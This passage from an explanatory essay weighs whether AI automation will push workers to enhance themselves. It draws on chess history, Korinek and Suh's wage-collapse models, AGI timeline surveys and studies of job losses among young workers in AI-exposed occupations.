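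They are also sceptical of brain implants. People already take in information efficiently by reading it on screens. To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into someone's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores these. Even if an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

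This is a good argument that enhancement won't let people keep up with superintelligence. But a worker who wants one of the remaining jobs only has to outperform the other applicants, not the AI, so she could still be under pressure to enhance herself. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement because they think smarter people might find a way out of the danger, and they also want AI development to stop.

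Real horses were reshaped before they were replaced. In the nineteenth century railways increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. American breeders imported large French Percherons to produce horses that could pull heavier loads. Then lorries and tractors took over the work, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares and learn another trade, so the history of horses is a better guide to the demand for human work than to what would happen to people who lost their work.

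### Chess with a computer

After IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine. Many people saw teams of people and computers as a model for the future of work.

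The human contribution shrank as the programs improved. There is no agreed date when it disappeared, but by the late 2010s a person who overruled a top program in a game of normal length was more likely to choose a worse move than a better one. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top games now end in draws. People were therefore useful partners for perhaps 15 or 20 years after the champion lost.

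People may stay useful for longer in other work than they did in chess. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can improve by playing against itself millions of times. A manager or a nurse rarely gets such clear feedback.

A cheap laptop now plays chess better than any professional, but professional chess also survived, because spectators want to watch people play. Competition still changes how players train and what they must put up with. They memorise openings that computers have analysed, and organisers check them for hidden phones.

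### Why wages could rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which work consists of many small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so when machines do most of them cheaply, the tasks that still need people become the scarce part of production and wages can rise.

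But workers who lose their tasks to machines move into the tasks that remain. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks can use, and some have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work. Investment in more machines delays this by making workers scarcer relative to machines.

Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything. If capital stayed at its starting level, Korinek and Suh's formula implies that wages would reach their lowest point once machines could do about 82% of tasks. With their settings, wages would then be a little over a third of what they were at the start.

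They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They keep rising, and output grows by about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | Every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI within 5 years | Every task | They collapse after about 3 years |
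| One burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then few | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

The simulations are illustrations, and small changes to the model can reverse the outcome. If a fixed resource such as minerals limits growth, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also speeds up research enough, workers can end up better off despite a collapse. Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy must be able to adapt because the possible outcomes differ so much.

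The model doesn't directly test the acceleration argument, because nobody in it can take a drug or get an implant. But it raises a problem for that argument. Human work is best paid while it is scarce, so a worker whose speed limits output has the most bargaining power when her employer most wants her to speed up. She could ask for shorter hours, or save enough to leave.

This would not protect everyone. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group whose tasks machines can't do earns more and more, while everyone else is paid no more than it costs to use a machine. A worker about to drop out of that group has a strong reason to change herself to stay in it.

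### Work that people might keep

People may keep some jobs because others want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough such jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they say these jobs might not last. If machine judges proved fairer than human judges, it could become hard to justify keeping human ones, and a robot priest might become impossible to tell from a human one.

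Keeping jobs for humans is also expensive. In another simulation, a government limits automation starting around year 14 to maximize wage growth. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. A rival country that did not limit automation would become far richer.

Slow adoption might give people more time than any deliberate limit would. Most American businesses have not yet adopted AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Nine years later, American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology. Radiologists do more than read scans, someone has to be legally responsible for a diagnosis, and doctors may order more scans when each takes less time.

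Jobs that depend on human contact can put their own pressure on workers to change. The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild described in *The Managed Heart* (1983) how Delta Air Lines trained flight attendants to feel warmly towards passengers as well as smile at them. If most of the remaining jobs were in care and hospitality, employers might focus less on workers' speed and more on their moods.

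### When full automation might arrive

In May 2023 Hinton estimated that AGI could arrive in 5 to 20 years, and Korinek and Suh based two of their scenarios on his range. Later that year, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about both "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", and they expected some kinds of automation to take much longer. The most recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and people with an excellent record of predicting events.

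| Forecast | What has to happen | Early date | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AGI | 2028 | None given, but his range ends in 2043 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 10% chance by 2037 | 2116 |
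| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job | 25% chance by 2039 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as for the experts | None given | 2047 |

The 2026 dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

The researchers' two middle dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The question's wording evidently affected the answers a great deal, so neither date is very reliable.

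The 2026 panel may be underestimating how fast AI is improving at software tasks. Its experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But succeeding at software tasks is still far from succeeding at every office job.

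Even if the AI arrives on the date the panel predicts, employers might not replace people with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes AI that costs up to five times as much as a human worker, and a company would have little reason to buy that for ordinary work. The definition also leaves out physical work, so employers could still need pickers and plumbers long after they stop needing accountants.

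### Young workers in exposed jobs

Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for signs of this in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

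Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. This looks more like replacement than pressure to adapt, although most of the people affected never held these jobs.

South Korea shows a similar pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the country's central bank found that industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the 285,000 jobs that people under 30 had lost since 2022. More people in their fifties found work in the same industries.

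In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) instead blame the falling junior share of new hires on remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. They studied 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries and found that the jobs most exposed to AI were largely the ones people could do from home. Taken separately, a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

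Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI in their data. They identified junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job seniority, which may explain part of the disagreement. The economist David Deming suggests in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the two causes are connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could process.

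Google economists instead pointed to higher interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) provide supporting evidence in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Using American unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Once they accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after the release explained almost nothing more.

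Unemployment records miss many new graduates, who have no job to lose. But Frank and colleagues examined LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for interest rates barely changes their estimate, and that the gap kept widening after those rates peaked.

Their result is more sensitive to education. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed jobs, from 18 percentage points to 9. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data. They describe the findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. AI has probably contributed to the more recent decline, but nobody can say confidently by how much.

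Reshaping and replacement could happen together for years, because if machines replace some beginners, the rest could come under more pressure to adapt. Suppose 100 graduates are competing for 50 jobs, and employers cut the number to 40. Ten fewer graduates get jobs, but all 100 have more reason to take a pill or work unpaid evenings if it would give them an edge.

### Pressures that would outlast paid work

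People with a guaranteed income and no job could still compete for partners, admiration or a house by the sea, and their gains would still depend on outranking others. Retired people already have cosmetic surgery, though no employer asks them to. Parents could also choose an embryo to improve a child's social standing, though few do so now. But someone who loses a contest for status would still have enough income to live on, and can often find friends who value other things.

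Dependence on AI services could be harder to escape. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the government required people to verify their identity with a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that people who had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits on average. If AI systems paid out incomes and provided medical care, a person who refused to deal with them could lose far more. She would also have less influence over the terms because she could not threaten to stop working.

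Governments might also watch people more closely for security. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if technology let small groups cause mass destruction. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities can stop attacks. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work might still fear attacks by a few of them, and mass unemployment could cause more unrest.

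### How long each constraint would take

Parents who choose an embryo in 2027 will have a twenty-year-old in about 2047, the year by which the median superforecaster expects AI to outperform professionals in every office job. If that forecast is right, a child selected to succeed at office work may reach adulthood just as demand for that work disappears. Brain implants for healthy workers would also need years of development and trials. Employers could therefore press workers into deep biological changes only if people and machines worked together for decades.

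Stimulants, quotas and monitoring software take very little time to introduce, so they could spread even if people remained useful for only a few more years. Most would end with the job, as would mandates to use AI at work, though a warehouse injury might last longer.

Psychological changes depend less on how long people keep their jobs. If relying on AI weakens people's ability to reason or write unaided, the loss could begin within months and continue after they stop working, when employers would have no reason to pay for retraining. People who rely on a chatbot for company or advice could also keep doing so without a job.

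Thomas and Sotala expect competition to transform people over a long period. If machines take over quickly, employers have no reason to finish the transformation, although parents, armies or people competing for status might continue it. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with one burst of automation, human labor becomes scarce again around year 9, which would again give employers a reason to make people work faster.
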